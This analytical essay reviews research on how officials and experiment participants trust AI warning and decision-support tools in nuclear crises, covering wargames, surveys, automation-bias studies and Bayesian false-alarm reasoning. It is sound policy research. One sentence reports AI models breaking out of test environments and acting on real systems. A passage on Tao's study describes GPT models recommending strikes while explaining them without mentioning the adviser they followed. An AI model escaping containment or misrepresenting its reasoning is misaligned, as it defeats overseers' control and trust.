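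Wehsener and colleagues think the exercise would probably have gone very differently with decision makers who had little technical background, because the AI researchers in the room knew the right questions to ask. They don't say whether such a group would have trusted the systems more or less. Without researchers present, officials might never have thought of poisoned data, or might have rejected the systems as incomprehensible. A real president's conference is unlikely to include an AI safety specialist, so the same doubts might not come up there.

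The two professions had not resolved their differences three years later. The Federation of American Scientists reports that several speakers described a "translation problem" at a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 people from the nuclear and AI fields. Policymakers often knew too little about current models to write precise rules, and AI developers often knew too little about nuclear operations to anticipate how their systems might behave in a crisis.

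### Systems left on but not relied upon

The players were wary of many of the systems but still willing to keep them running and to use the crisis to better measure their accuracy and reliability. Some would test a system in this way but were not comfortable using it. Some also suggested treating the systems as demonstrations and signaling to the adversary that the systems were still in development. Some were willing to move money from AI research to conventional forces and nuclear delivery systems.

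Testing during a crisis works better for some outputs than others. Advisers can wait a day to check a prediction that the rival's ships will leave port tomorrow, but they cannot check a warning of nuclear attack this way, because the first correct one would come during a real attack. Keeping the system on also exposes people to outputs they have agreed not to rely on. An adviser who has read "attack likely" may find it hard to ignore, and other experiments have found that people follow machines too readily.

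Players' views also depended on a tool's purpose. They found CasX, an algorithm for reducing casualties, fairly unproblematic, but DialY, which analysed the risk of escalation, was far more controversial. Some discussion suggested that DialY might be more appropriate for conventional operations, or would be useful if it offered ways to reduce that risk.

Wehsener and colleagues do not explain the difference. A plausible reason is that a casualty estimate depends largely on measurable things, such as where civilians live and what a weapon does, while an escalation estimate depends on how a rival leader will react, which nobody can measure in advance. A wrong estimate from DialY could also persuade leaders that a strike was safe when it would start a larger war. CasX looks more harmless because it seems to be used after leaders have decided to strike, although a low casualty estimate could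 make that decision easier.

Players also asked what "using" an algorithm would involve. One technical expert distinguished between using it to raise a hypothesis, where people still have to verify its suggestion of an attack, and using it to confirm one, where they treat its prediction as the verification. Technical participants generally thought the first use more defensible, and they wanted to begin verification by examining how the algorithm had reached its output.

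Suppose an algorithm wrongly flags one in 100 harmless troop movements. If an agency runs it on 10,000 harmless movements, it will produce about 100 false leads, which analysts can check and drop. If analysts run it only on ten harmless movements that already worry them, it will probably flag none. Using the algorithm to confirm suspicions therefore produces fewer errors, but each is more dangerous because analysts may stop looking once it flags a movement they already suspected.

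The calculation also assumes that the algorithm's errors are independent of the analysts' errors. If both depend on the same satellite image, the algorithm may repeat the analysts' mistake, in which case its agreement is not further evidence that they are right. People may also trust a machine more readily when its output matches their own judgment.

### Whether daily use of AI has reduced the distrust

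When the BOUNDAR(ies) results appeared in February 2023, ChatGPT had been public for less than three months. Wehsener and colleagues could not tell whether the players' distrust came from unfamiliarity. They asked whether officials needed to know more about AI or only needed access to people who did. They thought the distrust might fade, since automated systems already played a large part in intelligence and surveillance.

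Officials are now much more familiar with AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security specialists between April and July 2026. About 87 per cent were serving or former government employees, and most respondents used AI tools at least several times a week. Yet in their written answers, they widely agreed that current systems make too many errors to replace expert judgement. Many regarded hallucination, in which a model produces plausible but false statements, as an inherent fault that requires detailed human checking.

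Respondents' opinion of AI in nuclear command and control "tilts negative", and they feared an accident more than any other outcome. Yet 73 per cent named intelligence analysis and early warning among the functions that could benefit most from AI, though the question did not limit early warning to missile attack. The two results fit the behaviour of the BOUNDAR(ies) players, who wanted the systems running but did not want to depend on them. In April 2025 the head of the Institute for Security and Technology also described NC3 operators as distrustful of new tools.

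The survey is weak evidence of a trend. The institute that ran BOUNDAR(ies) also ran the survey, recruiting people through professional networks and receiving 111 responses to 350 invitations. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may contain too many people with a particular interest in AI's risks. They asked for opinions rather than testing people in a crisis, so their results cannot show whether the gap between human and machine sources has narrowed since 2023. The same people might be warier now, because the survey closed on 15 July, shortly before AI companies disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and acted against real systems.

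The experiment by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to measuring behaviour. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, looked at pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice and could change their answer. The experiment varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether that source had been tested extensively or was still being tested.

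Cadets changed their answers after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from well-tested advisers and 4.6 per cent of those from advisers still under test. The rates were almost the same for algorithms and people (6.5 and 6.1 per cent). BOUNDAR(ies) did not make a matched comparison between human and machine advisers, and the cadets' results suggest that its players may have been reacting more to the missing test results than to the machine. But each cadet worked alone, judging pictures in seconds with no war at stake, so the result may not apply to a group of senior advisers.

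Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and followed wrong advice in only 3.9 per cent. These figures may overstate the cadets' aversion to AI advice, because they seem to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The figures come from the five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 trials with advice (236 × 5 × 4/9), close to the 516 analysed. Kahn and colleagues also accept that some cadets may have kept their first answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the AI.

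The cadets' attitudes also suggest that familiarity with AI does not necessarily produce trust in it. They knew more about AI than university-educated people of similar age and were more excited by it, but they were less likely to think it was more accurate than humans. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the public sample answered in 2022.

If people do respond mainly to evidence of testing, it matters who does the testing. Respondents to the 2026 survey complained that the government cannot independently evaluate AI systems and relies on industry's claims about what the systems can do. An adviser who trusted a warning system because of its test record might then be relying on claims by the company that sold it.

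## Players who follow a machine warning against the evidence

The advisers in BOUNDAR(ies) mostly distrusted their AI tools. In at least one other experiment, though, some people followed an AI system's recommendation to order a nuclear strike when the data they had gave little reason to. To call that a mistake, a researcher needs some idea of how likely an attack was, given everything the players could see.

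### How far an alarm should move a player

The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which combines what a person believed before an alarm with what the alarm adds. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* applies it to the American warning system, with probability meaning a degree of belief. The rule is:

P(attack | alarm) = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the prior, the chance of an attack given what was known before the alarm. The detection rate, d, is the share of real attacks that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless situations that do.

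Suppose a system catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 assessments when there is no attack. On a quiet day, the prior probability of an attack might be 1 in 100,000. Ten million such assessments would include 100 attacks and produce 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so an alarm would mean about a 1 per cent chance of attack. In a grave crisis, the prior probability might be 1 in 50. Then 100,000 assessments would include 2,000 attacks and produce 1,980 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so an alarm would mean about a 95 per cent chance of attack.

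The machine is the same in both cases, and only the political situation differs. Believing the alarm is a serious error on the quiet day but may be sound reasoning in the crisis. However, the prior is a judgement, and players can easily count the crisis twice if the software has already used the political tension to reach its estimate.

Bayes' rule also doesn't determine how to respond to a warning. People tolerate fire alarms that are mostly false because, as Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* points out, leaving a building is little trouble. A 1 per cent chance of nuclear attack justifies waking the president and checking the radars, but not launching. Even at 95 per cent, a launch has a 1 in 20 chance of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. An exercise that records only whether players "trusted" a warning can't distinguish a group that raises its alert level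 from one that fires.

Better technology could justify more deference to machine warnings. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the case that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. If the false-alarm rate in the example fell to 1 in 100,000, an alarm on the quiet day would be right about half the time.

### Agreement between sources that share data

A second alarm can greatly strengthen the evidence of an attack. Each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by d/f, which is 990 in the example. On the quiet day, the first alarm raises the odds from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. If a second system with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first system's, the odds rise to nearly 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 per cent.

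If both systems read the same satellite feed and make the same mistakes, the second system's agreement adds no information, and the chance of attack stays at 1 per cent. If the second system repeats half of the first one's false alarms, its agreement raises the chance to only about 2 per cent. Players who see two systems agree therefore need to know what data each one uses, which few briefing packets would include.

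Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, discusses the training tape that set off the 1979 alarm. Because a realistic tape contains all the data that the sensors would report in a real attack, Lin thinks an AI system assigned to merge those data would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real.

### Why nobody knows the false-alarm rate

Engineers can count a system's false alarms in peacetime, since every day without an attack is a test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 independent assessments without a false alarm, which is feasible. But in a crisis, missile units leave their bases, forces rehearse, and one side may jam the other's satellites, so the system has to assess situations that its peacetime record barely covers. If its false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 50 under those conditions, the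 alarm that seemed 95 per cent certain would be right only half the time.

At a public debate covered in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, Paul Scharre, who once led a Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons policy, argued that a good peacetime record could make matters worse. People might stop checking a system that had always been right, and a crisis could then expose it to new conditions.

The detection rate is even harder to establish because there are no real attacks to test on, and this affects the false-alarm rate too. Engineers can nearly always reduce false alarms by making a system less sensitive, but it will then miss more attacks, and they cannot be sure how many. Lin argues more generally that people can recognise a bad output only if they have some truth to compare it with, and considers AI poorly suited to judging an adversary's intentions for this reason.

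An organiser who tells players that a fictional system has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 gives them a figure that a real president would not have. Organisers need to supply the rate so that they can interpret the players' decisions, but doing so removes one of the best reasons to doubt a warning.

### An experiment in Petrov's position

Tao's undergraduate thesis, which Tao summarises in *AI-nuclear integration*, tested 113 people on roughly the problem that Petrov faced. Each participant read about five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. Some indicators were reassuring and others alarming, such as a sudden near-silence in the enemy's communications. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first.

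A control group saw only the indicators. The other two groups also saw a risk assessment, which they believed came from a language model trained on military and nuclear security data. Tao had manipulated these assessments. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched, so they could judge their own accuracy and the system's. In the "Robust AI" group, the system's assessments roughly matched the outcomes all four times. In the "Brittle AI" group, the system failed once by reporting an unreasonably high risk in a calm situation.

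The fifth crisis tested whether participants would follow the system against the evidence. The indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the system gave a 67 per cent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike. In the Robust AI group 31.4 per cent of participants struck, compared with 8.8 per cent of the control group and 9.1 per cent of the Brittle AI group. The Robust AI group also raised its own estimates of the risk, while the Brittle AI group did not do so significantly.

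With 113 participants, those percentages correspond to 11 people out of 35, 3 out of 34 and 4 out of 44. The main finding depends on comparing 11 launches with 3. The true gap between those two groups could plausibly be from about 5 to 40 percentage points, so the direction of the effect is fairly convincing but its size is uncertain. Most of the Robust AI group, 24 of the 35, did not strike even after four good assessments and an explicit recommendation.

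The system used the same 25 indicators that the 11 players could read, so it had no extra information, only a different way of weighing them. Deferring to a better analyst can be reasonable, but four successes are weak evidence that the system was one. A system that was right only half the time would have a one-in-16 chance of getting four in a row right. Even a player who fully accepted the 67 per cent figure would be taking a one-in-three chance of starting a nuclear war that the enemy had not intended.

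The system's exact figure may have affected how many participants launched. Across all the crises, participants tended to launch once they put the risk above about 61 per cent. The system's output was just above that threshold, so people who adopted its number would tend to launch. An output of 55 per cent might have misled them just as much about the danger but led to far fewer launches.

Unlike Petrov's system, which reported missiles already in flight, Tao's system predicted what North Korea would do, and no second sensor could check that prediction before the deadline.

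Tao acknowledges that the experiment had no group with a human adviser. People might have followed a confident human analyst just as readily, so the problem may be deference to advice in general. The participants also differed greatly from the people who would take part in a president's conference. Their average age was 27, and 68 per cent reported no significant relevant expertise. About 7 per cent knew nuclear security well, and 9 per cent had some military affiliation. They decided alone, so nobody could ask them why they believed the system when the indicators looked calm.

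Tao gives reasons to expect either more or less deference to the machine in a real crisis. Leaders would probably think harder than survey participants and be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But they would also be under more stress, and might be using a system that analysed thousands of indicators and had been right for years. Tao's most plausible worry is this last difference, since four good results were enough to change some people's decisions.

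Tao also ran the test on two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. With the "robust" adviser, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5's explanation described the indicators themselves as alarming and did not mention the adviser. If a government used one model to check another, leaders could see two matching assessments with no sign that the second had copied the first. Tao recommends running such systems separately and training them on different data.

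### Evidence from soldiers and cadets

Recent studies of military people have found less deference than Tao did. Kahn and colleagues compared their West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who did the same task. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of trials with an AI adviser, and the cadets did so in 3.9 per cent. Both rates include trials in which the AI was right, so this error was impossible. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

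The public sample scored 52 per cent on the practice pictures, barely better than guessing, while the cadets scored 77 per cent. People who cannot do a task themselves are right to rely on advice, so skill could explain some of the gap in reliance between the two groups, but the gap remains after adjusting for practice scores. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain it, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove this with their data.

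Their public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. According to Horowitz's summary, people with little knowledge and experience of AI were overconfident in it and more prone to automation bias. Officials who use chatbots every day may still know little about how a warning system fails.

The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is the source of the aversion findings that Schneier quoted. The researchers tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real AI targeting system. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they found no evidence of automation bias. Participants instead showed aversion, approving fewer strikes when the intelligence came from the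 system than when it came from human officers. This gap closed when they received more detailed information.

This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests. But comparing approval rates measures which source people prefer, not how often they would catch a mistaken recommendation. Rejecting a recommendation also has different consequences in nuclear warning. An officer who rejects a doubtful target usually loses one opportunity to attack, while a president who rejects a nuclear warning may believe that the country's forces will be destroyed within minutes, which makes doubt feel much more dangerous.

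*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian study by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, tested software that labels people and objects on a screen. Participants in simulated battlefield scenes had to decide whether to shoot, with or without the labels. The labels made no significant difference in simple situations, where people were confident in what they could see. But an officer in a nuclear command centre cannot see the missiles, and has to compare the machine's conclusion with data that other software has already processed.

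Older laboratory work is less reassuring. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect aid. Those with the aid did worse, because they missed events it failed to flag and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The cadets' experiment could not detect missed events of this kind, because the adviser always gave advice when it should have. In early warning, such an error would mean missing an attack because no alarm sounded.

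Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Tao's result follows the same pattern. A better warning system makes fewer errors but gives operators less practice in catching them.

### Is a human in the loop enough?

The United States, Britain, France and China have made statements about keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions. Participants at a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI X Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) noted that there was no agreement on what such statements require in practice. Lin points out that keeping a human in "the loop" clearly covers the decision to launch, but may or may not cover the assessment of early-warning data.

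The argument for relying on a human is that a person can doubt a machine's warning for reasons outside the machine's analysis, as Petrov did. Lin objects that the person may have no independent information on which to base that doubt. Lin imagines a fully automated chain from the satellites and radars to a high-confidence recommendation on the leader's desk. A human would still make the decision, as promised, but everything that person knew would have come from the AI system, whereas Tao's participants had the 25 indicators.

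A human approver is in effect a second source, and adds less when relying on the same data as the system. An officer with separate information, such as from a phone call to a radar site, can greatly change the odds that a warning is real, but one who sees only the system's output and usually accepts it adds almost nothing, even if their approval is formally required.

AI can also remove options before anyone sees them. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from automation bias, in which people give too little weight to options they can see. A president might choose carefully among three responses without learning that the system had dropped a fourth, which was to wait. Training people to be sceptical of what is on the screen would not solve this problem.

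Staff can also pass on a false alarm without being biased. Kahn and colleagues note that, under standing procedures, personnel might have to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who followed such a procedure would be doing the job correctly, and the fault would lie with the commanders who wrote it.

Kahn (2025) says in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that a human in the loop gives "a false sense of security". But Kahn does not conclude that people should always have more control. F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick when they take off from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer handles the launch more safely than they do. The Navy can check that judgement against every launch. A nuclear warning system has no comparable record, so the case for letting it operate without human intervention is much weaker.

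### Training and interface design

Kahn's main reply to the problem is that armed forces have unusual power over how their people use machines, through testing, doctrine and training. Tao's Brittle AI group offers some support for this, since after a single failure in training its members launched about as rarely as people with no AI advice.

That result is a limited guide to training. The training and the test a few minutes later both used the same kind of failure, an exaggerated risk. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the lesson would last through months of uneventful shifts or help people notice a different fault. The test also included no well-founded warnings, so the training might have led people to reject those too. Horowitz thinks a little excess doubt could be useful in detecting missile attacks, to guard against automation bias.

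Interface design may matter as much as training. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that the best designs encourage people to question an output and verify it independently. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes the opposite kind of design, with a siren and a red screen like those Petrov faced. These get an operator's attention but can also encourage automation bias.

The order in which people see information could explain part of the difference between the experiments. The West Point cadets answered before they received advice, while Tao's participants saw the system's assessment first. In early warning the alarm normally comes first, so a watch officer cannot form an independent view before seeing it. But the officer could record at the start of each shift how likely an attack seemed. The screen could then show the separate satellite and radar readings before the system's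 overall conclusion, and mark which readings shared a source.

Explanations are a less certain remedy. In the Israeli study, extra detail raised trust that had been too low, but similar detail could make a wrong warning more persuasive. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, adds that making advanced models easier to interpret reduces their performance somewhat, and that tight deadlines leave little time to verify their outputs anyway.

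*AI for Military Decision Making*, from Georgetown University's CSET, recommends that units appoint an officer to document the system's flaws and its users' mistakes. In a warning centre, such a log could show staff how often the system had been wrong lately and how often they had missed its errors. But it would contain mostly small, everyday errors, so it might be little help in predicting how the system would behave in a crisis.

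Lin also wants AI functions to be separable, so that people can keep working competently when the AI fails. A command centre could test this in a drill by switching off the AI system and asking its officers to assess an attack using the separate satellite and radar reports. If they could not, they would have little basis for overruling the system when it was on.

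## Groups that trust the machine when it agrees with them

The expert advisers in BOUNDAR(ies) discounted their AI tools, while some people in the experiment modelled on Petrov's situation followed one towards a nuclear strike. Results from a workshop held by the London-based European Leadership Network suggest that the same people may do both. Pogrebna and Paul report that its players embraced an AI system's output when it supported their existing views and dismissed it when it did not.

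### One crisis played three times

The players came from the organisation's network of younger leaders and included strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists, technology developers and policy professionals. They worked in groups on an early prototype of what the organisers call a digital twin. In engineering, a digital twin is a virtual copy of a real object, such as a jet engine, that changes as data arrive from the original. Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Technological complexity and risk reduction*, propose that nuclear-armed states use digital twins to rehearse crises and look for weaknesses in their command systems. The prototype was much simpler, running one fixed crisis and covering only AI, deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) and offensive cyber operations.

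Each group played the crisis three times. In the first round, players had only intelligence updates, diplomatic options and their own discussion. In the second, the organisers added AI-made misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept all this and added warnings about bias, which appeared before the group discussed a decision. The warnings marked points where bias might enter but did not recommend a choice. Afterwards, the players compared the rounds' outcomes and discussed where biases had appeared and whether the warnings had made a difference.

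The simulation also included an AI decision-support tool that gave threat warnings, probabilities and predictions, often on a dashboard. Pogrebna and Paul were studying how the tool's presence affected people, not how accurate it was, and they do not say which rounds included it or whether its outputs were correct. Without this information, readers cannot tell when a group was right to reject it. In a round full of planted misinformation, groups were presumably right to doubt some of what was on the screen.

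### Agreement taken as confirmation

When the tool's output matched a group's expectations, players tended to treat it as support for their view rather than as new evidence to examine. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one said. When the output contradicted them, they were more likely to put it aside than to ask why. But players also said that people who are unsure of their own judgement may use the machine as a crutch.

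This finding is closer to a well-informed hypothesis than a measurement, because it is hard to tell how much of this the players did themselves. Pogrebna and Paul write in their summary that trust in AI "was shown to be highly selective". In the main text, they mostly report what players thought real decision-makers would do, though a few remarks describe the players' own conduct. They don't say how many players or groups took part, how often a group followed or rejected the tool, or which rounds ended in escalation.

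The hypothesis is still useful because it explains how the same people could show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. Suppose a group is convinced that a rival is bluffing. It might show automation bias by accepting an AI system's report that an attack is unlikely without asking what data the system used, even though other reports point to danger. The next day, it might show algorithm aversion by dismissing the system's report of launch preparations as too unreliable to take seriously, despite the system's good record. A researcher who averaged the group's trust over the two days would find a moderate level and miss both errors.

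Researchers more often treat automation bias and algorithm aversion as opposites. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes them this way and says that the type of task and the level of automation indicate which will dominate. Kahn and colleagues reason that strong automation bias rules out algorithm aversion. That may be true of a person's average level of trust, but someone whose trust changes from one warning to the next can show both.

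Players can reasonably trust an AI system somewhat more when it agrees with them. Suppose a player is 80 per cent sure that no attack is coming, and thinks the system is equally likely to be good (right nine times in ten) or useless (right half the time). If the system reports no attack, the chance that it is good rises from 50 to about 60 per cent, because a good system is more likely than a useless one to agree with someone who is probably right. If it reports an attack, that chance falls to about 34 per cent, but the player should also become less sure that no attack is coming, dropping from 80 to about 63 per cent. It is a mistake to lower trust in the system without also revising the original view.

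In early warning, this mistake would make a false alarm most dangerous when leaders already expect an attack. Before the simulation began, many players already assumed that any conciliatory signal from an adversary would be a trick. A group that thinks this way might accept a mistaken report of launch preparations and dismiss a correct one that the rival was standing down its missiles. Agreement could also make leaders too relaxed. One player remarked that a confident AI prediction of low risk could tempt them into bolder moves.

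### Confident speakers, early consensus and charts

Someone who doubts the machine in a president's conference has to contradict colleagues as well. Players noticed that people deferred to whoever spoke confidently or seemed to have technical expertise, even in an informal exercise. One group discussed how officials might act on a doubtful reading of ambiguous data only because a confident person had proposed it.

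Many groups argued, but players widely agreed that a provisional consensus was hard to reopen, especially when others were eager to move on. An AI output could make this worse by backing whoever spoke first. If nine advisers then go along with that speaker, their agreement adds little evidence, though it may feel like ten separate judgements. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people became more confident when opinions agreed, even though those opinions merely repeated one another.

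Players said the dashboard's graphs, sliders and confidence intervals made the tool's outputs seem credible even when its reasoning was unclear. Several groups also thought such a system could set the pace of a meeting, because people would stop and turn to each new output. The timing of the outputs could then affect a decision even if nobody fully believed them.

Players expected leaders to fear missing a real attack more than reacting to a false alarm. One referred to "strategic pessimism", the idea that leaders often have to assume the worst about an adversary's intentions. If a leader considers the two errors equally bad, acting makes sense only when an attack is more likely than not, but the threshold falls to a probability of about 9 per cent (1/11) if the leader considers a missed attack ten times worse.

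That ratio is hard to defend for a country whose forces can survive a first strike. But the players did not describe the fear as irrational. They thought that institutions often reward escalation and leaders may choose whatever they could most easily defend afterwards. Pogrebna and Paul report this as the players' view of leaders, and do not show that any group itself acted on a low probability.

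### What the bias warnings changed

Pogrebna and Paul do not report whether the third round went better than the second. They asked the players whether the warnings had influenced their decisions, but did not publish the answers.

Every group played the rounds in the same order, so even a clear improvement would have been hard to interpret. By the third round, players had seen the crisis twice, knew how to use the simulation and had been thinking about bias throughout, as the organisers had asked. Any of these could have improved their decisions without the warnings. A decline would have been just as hard to interpret, since players might have been tired or bored. Varying the order would help only partly, because groups that read the warnings early would still remember them in later rounds. Using separate groups for each version would be better.

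The order also makes the first two rounds harder to compare. The organisers added misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption at the same time, so they could not have told which one caused a change.

The warnings came from the European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)* (2024), a guide for policymakers that lists "automation bias and trust gaps" among the risks. In October 2024 the organisation held a two-day workshop on two prototype simulations, partly to evaluate whether the framework reduced risk in a nuclear crisis. The organisation's *Technological complexity and risk reduction* (2024) reports that the workshop supported the framework's measures. However, the organisation was evaluating its own framework, and the paper presents experts' feedback but does not compare crises played with and without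 the measures.

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested whether officials follow an algorithm's advice mainly when it fits their stereotypes ("selective adherence"). They did not find this pattern among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias, but the study had no comparable group of officials who had not lived through it. If they are right, awareness can help, though a national scandal is a much stronger lesson than a message on a screen.

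A group might treat a machine's warning about bias as selectively as its other output. Players who are sure of their view could read "bias may enter here" and assume it refers to the colleague who disagrees. Players also can't tell from the warning which view is wrong, and it might lead them to doubt a correct alarm. Pogrebna and Paul suggest that better tools could make people state their assumptions and consider alternatives. In a simple version, each adviser would privately write down an estimate before seeing the AI's output or hearing anyone speak.

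### Selective trust outside nuclear exercises

Other professions provide firmer evidence. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, gave 124 Dutch police officers short accounts of a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. The officers had to choose between two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system recommended, at random, either the place that police experience favoured or the other one. Officers rated recommendations that fitted their experience at about 5.3 on average on a seven-point scale of trustworthiness, and those that went against it at about 4.9. Adding an explanation made no significant difference.

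The gap is small, and officers still rated the contrary advice above the middle of the scale. The gap may also reflect sound judgment rather than bias. Officers had told the researchers that cash-machine robbers nearly always escape by motorway, so a system that sends police elsewhere may deserve less trust.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of American caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers attended to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score differed from their own judgement, they explained the difference away by saying that the algorithm relied too much on old data or didn't account for the context. They rarely changed a decision to match the score, but they did not object to the tool on principle. Players in the nuclear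 workshop described similar behaviour, and here the researchers had a record of what people said while deciding. However, a warning of nuclear attack would be an extreme score, and so harder to ignore.

People with less expertise behave differently. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues asked 81 people, mostly recruited through personal networks, to choose a diagnosis for each of eight fictional patients. A recorded AI recommendation then agreed or disagreed with each choice. Participants changed their answer 45.7 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed and 1.2 per cent of the time when it agreed. The first figure is more informative than the difference between the two, which is not evidence of bias because people have little reason to change an answer after hearing that it is right. Participants' confidence rose after agreement and barely changed after disagreement.

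Experts sometimes defer to algorithms too. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimates even though they had strongly disagreed at first, although people often discount advice that is far from their own view.

### Can selective trust explain both distrust and deference?

Selective trust could reconcile the results of the nuclear exercises if it depends on both whether the machine agrees with people and how sure they are of their own view. Confident people would accept the machine's assessment when it matched their view and resist it when it didn't, while unsure people would follow it either way. The BOUNDAR(ies) players were specialists and probably had firm views, whereas most participants in the Petrov-type experiment were not specialists and saw the machine's assessment first. The West Point cadets also fit this explanation. They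 were fairly good at the task, committed to their answers before receiving advice, and seldom changed them.

But this explanation was formed after the results were known, and simpler ones are possible. The people who deferred had seen evidence of their system's accuracy, while the BOUNDAR(ies) players had not, and that difference alone might explain the contrast. No one knows what the BOUNDAR(ies) players believed before they saw the tools' outputs, so the tools may not have contradicted them. The explanation can also fit any result if researchers may call people "unsure" whenever they defer.

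A proper test would have to record each player's view, and their confidence in it, before they saw the machine's output. It would also have to separate selective trust from the fear of missing an attack. Organisers could give some groups a reassuring briefing, in which the rival is winding down a military exercise, and others an alarming one, in which it is dispersing its missiles. Each group would then receive either an attack warning or an all-clear from the same AI system, with the same stated track record.

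| Group's view before the output | AI output | Prediction if trust is selective | Prediction if groups mainly fear missing an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | All-clear | Accept | Discount |
| Calm | Attack warning | Discount | Accept |
| Alarmed | All-clear | Discount | Discount |
| Alarmed | Attack warning | Accept | Accept |

The two explanations predict the same behaviour in alarmed groups but opposite behaviour in calm ones. Organisers therefore cannot distinguish between them by repeating an exercise that always begins deep in a crisis.

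Researchers could collect private estimates after the output and compare how far each player had moved with the change that the system's record justified. Transcripts like the caseworkers' would show who first mentioned the output and whether anyone questioned it. Some groups should receive the same message from a human analyst, because selective trust may have little to do with machines. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which advice that agreed with people made them more certain. In the same experiment, people who heeded advice used it much the same way whether it came from an AI or from their peers.

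Such a test would need many players. Suppose 80 per cent of groups accepted outputs that agreed with them and 40 per cent accepted outputs that disagreed. Researchers would need about 46 groups, each making one decision, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. With five players in a group, that is 230 people, compared with the nearly 150 who took part in On the Radar. Testing calm and alarmed groups separately would take about twice as many people.

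## Decisions under shortened time

A president who asks for more evidence of an attack may lose the chance to launch before the missiles land. The time available depends on where the missiles come from and how long they have been in flight when the president hears of them.

### From launch to impact

Shanahan points out that some nuclear decisions could take days or weeks, while launch on warning may leave only minutes. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, estimates that a Russian land-based missile would hit the United States about 30 minutes after launch, and that the president would have only a few of those minutes to decide. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) puts the available time at tens of minutes at best, and possibly far less. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast has less distance to cover, and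 public estimates usually put its flight time at about 10 to 15 minutes.

The table divides one flight of each kind into stages. In the land-based case, the president has 15 minutes, the limit in a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit. The other divisions are illustrative, because real stages would overlap and vary.

| Stage | Land-based missile (minutes after launch) | Submarine missile, with every stage hurried |
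|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Officers assess the warning and reach the president | 1 to 8 | 1 to 5 |
| The president hears the briefing and chooses | 8 to 23 | 5 to 10 |
| Staff send the order and crews launch | 23 to 30 | 10 to 15 |

In the land-based case, the other stages take 15 minutes in all. If they took as long in the submarine case, the president would have no time to decide.

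The deadline applies mainly to the American missiles in silos, whose locations Russia knows. American submarines at sea could still retaliate after the deadline.

### Where AI could save time or use it up

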